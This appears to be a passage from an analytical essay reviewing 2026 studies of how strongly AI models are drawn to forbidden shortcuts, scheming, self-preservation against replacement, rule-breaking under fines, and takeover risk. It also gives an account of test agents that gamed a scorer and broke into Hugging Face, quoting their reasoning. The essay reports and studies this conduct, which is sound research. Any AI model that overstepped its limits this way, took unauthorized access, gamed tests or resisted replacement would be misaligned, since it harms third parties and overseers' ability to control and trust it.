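*Instrumental Choices* comes closer to measuring how strong the incentives are, because it varies how useful a forbidden shortcut is. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget is about to run out. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. Several shortcuts involve acquiring resources or interfering with a shutdown, while others are ordinary rule-breaking.

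The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three times on eight versions of each task. That makes 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. This overall figure is like the rates in the earlier studies, but the differences between versions are more informative:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
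|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| The same, but the official route is blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

Models took a permitted shortcut far more often when it was useful, so the behaviour depends at least partly on what they have to gain. Blocking the official route had the largest effect. In the break-even formula, blocking it lowers N, the value of the best alternative, from the value of success to the value of failure.

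In more than 80% of runs, the models did not take the shortcut, even with the official route blocked. Some may not have found it or managed to use it. But in one of these runs, GPT-5.5 reported that it couldn't cover the budget shortfall without the finance department's approval, and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, faced the same obstacle and transferred the credits.

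Calling the task critical made no difference, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that a shortcut's usefulness matters more than verbal pressure. However, the formula predicts the same result for a model that cares a lot about the stakes. When the official route was open, models completed nearly 99% of the tasks. If both routes lead to success, raising the value of success makes both more valuable by the same amount, so the shortcut still offers no advantage. A better test of the incentive's strength would block the official route and then vary the stakes, but none of the eight versions does both.

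The averages also hide large differences between models. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In a follow-up, the researchers reran three of the tasks on the two Gemini models with the official route blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck. Reporting counted as completing the task, so it gave them a better alternative to the shortcut. But a simple reminder of the rules also reduced the number to 4 of 18, so the better alternative may not have caused the drop, and with so few runs it's hard to tell.

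Confusion about instructions explains few of these cases. AI reviewers examined all 86 and judged that 83 were real shortcuts. In 69 of those, the model opened a document stating the rules before it broke them. Models clearly mentioned that they might be in a test in only 11 runs, and in 10 of those they didn't take the shortcut, though a model could also suspect a test without mentioning it. Role-play is harder to rule out, but the tasks avoid fictional characters and dramatic threats.

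In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues also varied the stakes, how closely people oversaw the model, and how much it could influence the outcome. They tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Elstner reports that models almost never schemed under ordinary conditions. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts the researchers wrote to encourage independence and commitment to a goal could raise the rate a lot, but instructions taken from real products rarely did.

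This design could distinguish a weak incentive from a strong one if the models sometimes schemed. When the rate of scheming is close to zero throughout, we learn only that the incentive never outweighed the models' inhibitions and other reasons not to scheme. We can't tell whether the incentive was almost strong enough or absent.

### When a better replacement is available

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing its current AI system with one that scores up to five percentage points higher on standard tests. They varied this gap to change how much the company would lose by keeping its current system. Each model judged every scenario twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. The researchers counted it as self-preservation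 when a model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

A model that based its answer only on the scores would give the same answer in both roles. Of the 23 models, 13 gave contradictory answers across the two roles in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The contradictions were most common when the replacement was less than two points better, and became rarer as the gap grew. The share at a given cost also falls as the cost rises, so this pattern is consistent with a common but weak incentive. But any slight influence, including the wording of the role, would matter most when the two options are nearly equal. A model that argued for whichever system it was playing would produce the same pattern without wanting to survive.

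Results from changes to the prompt fit both explanations. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers without extended reasoning contradicted itself 76.6% of the time. This fell to 48.3% when the researchers told it to put the company's interests above its own, and to 32.1% when they told it to accept replacement. Such large drops from one added sentence suggest that the incentive isn't very strong, but the sentence may only have changed how the model understood its role. Mentioning in the prompt that this was an evaluation also lowered the rate, at least for the version that reasons at length, where it fell from 33.2% to 19.7%.

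Migliarini and colleagues then made self-preservation more harmful by making the current system a security risk that was more likely to write malicious or unsafe code. They tested six models and concluded that the bias does not depend on the kind of trade-off. But compared with the original scenarios, the rate fell by 11 to 18 points for three models and rose by 2 to 13 points for the other three. The models were also only giving advice about a hypothetical decision, with no real system to replace.

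### When breaking a rule has a price

Few experiments have varied the price of failure in steps. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, did so for ordinary rule-breaking. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant that had to order printer toner while watching costs and delivery times. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost at least $2,400. (The certified suppliers were slower as well.)

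The researchers described fines of three sizes. For each, we can work out how likely the fine has to be before breaking the rule stops saving money:

| Fine | How the prompt described the chance of an audit | Chance of a fine at which breaking the rule stops saving money |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Unlikely | 100% |
| $4,800 | Possible | 50% |
| $7,200 | Likely | 33% |

Most models didn't behave as if they cared only about money. A model that did would break the rule when there was no fine or a small one, and obey when the fine was large. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. Adding the small fine made seven models less obedient, while the other five still obeyed every time. Gemini 3 Flash went from obeying in 100% of runs to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%.

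Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. The fine turned an obligation into a price that parents could choose to pay. This complicates using penalties to measure how strongly a model tends to seek power. A penalty makes failure worse, but mentioning it may also weaken an inhibition against breaking rules. A model that breaks more rules after researchers add a small penalty therefore did not necessarily have more to gain. Comparing several penalties with the same wording would partly avoid this problem.

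Gemini 3 Flash didn't consistently choose the cheaper option either. When the prompt called certification optional but described the large fine as likely, it chose a certified supplier in only 18% of runs, although the fine would probably have made an uncertified one more expensive. Models rarely overlooked the rule when they broke it. Across the whole study, they mentioned it in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations.

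### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account of what the agents were trying to do is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to exploit one specified weakness in a program. The test's designers estimate that the specified weakness is impossible to exploit in around 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

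METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in gaining access or shared infrastructure more generally. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. (METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.)

Breaking into another company is a drastic step toward an aim as modest as passing a test. One explanation is that the agents thought they had little to lose. An agent with an impossible task would fail if it did nothing. If a failed attack left it no worse off and it had no objection to attacking, any chance of success made the attempt worthwhile, however little it cared about passing.

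Some of the agents' reasoning fits this explanation. One was deciding whether to end its own run early in an experiment that might help the others. It believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, and described its utility as "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which still expected to pass and so had something to lose, considered tampering with the scoring. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%, so it abandoned the plan.

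Participation also rose as the attack became easier. About 20% of the agents on their shared message board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and the share then rose quickly to over 90%. But during the same period, the agents could also see others joining, and some of them were assigning work.

Some agents gave up a real chance of passing to help the rest, so having little to lose can't fully explain the behavior. METR often found agents describing the others as peers or a collective that they wanted to help. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have contributed.

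The agents had some inhibitions. One refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access, although the agents involved were already using systems without authorization. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

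Confusion about the task is therefore a poor explanation for the agents' behaviour. In the transcripts that METR checked for such confusion, agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. Knowing that they were in a test doesn't account for their behaviour either, because Hugging Face was a real company and they understood that they had no permission to attack it.

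The incident illustrates on a small scale how a weak incentive can be enough when an act seems easy and carries little risk, but it doesn't show that the incentive was weak, because nobody varied what the agents stood to lose. If OpenAI had given similar agents the same impossible tasks and a believable warning that any attack would end their run and erase what they had achieved, a large drop in participation would have pointed to a weak incentive. METR's investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

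The incident also does not show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never found the message board. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and many had impossible tasks. Their behaviour is much more informative about that model under those conditions than about AI systems in general.

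### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic published a report in August 2026 on the catastrophic risks from its models. The report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, as well as automated research and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online guide to the report. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to be low as of July.

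METR assessed this claim in October, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

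If limited ability is the main reason risk is low, the absence of catastrophe is very weak evidence about incentives. A model that would try to take control at a 5% chance of success and one that would try only at 95% look equally safe while each has only a 1% chance. METR's conclusion is consistent with either kind of model, and it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

Researchers can learn more from smaller acts that current models can already carry out, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with a shutdown, because a model's choice in these cases doesn't depend only on whether it would succeed. An experiment that varied the benefits and penalties could measure how strong the incentives for these acts are now. Extrapolating from the results to a takeover would still be risky, because a takeover would offer much larger benefits and models might have much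 stronger inhibitions against it.
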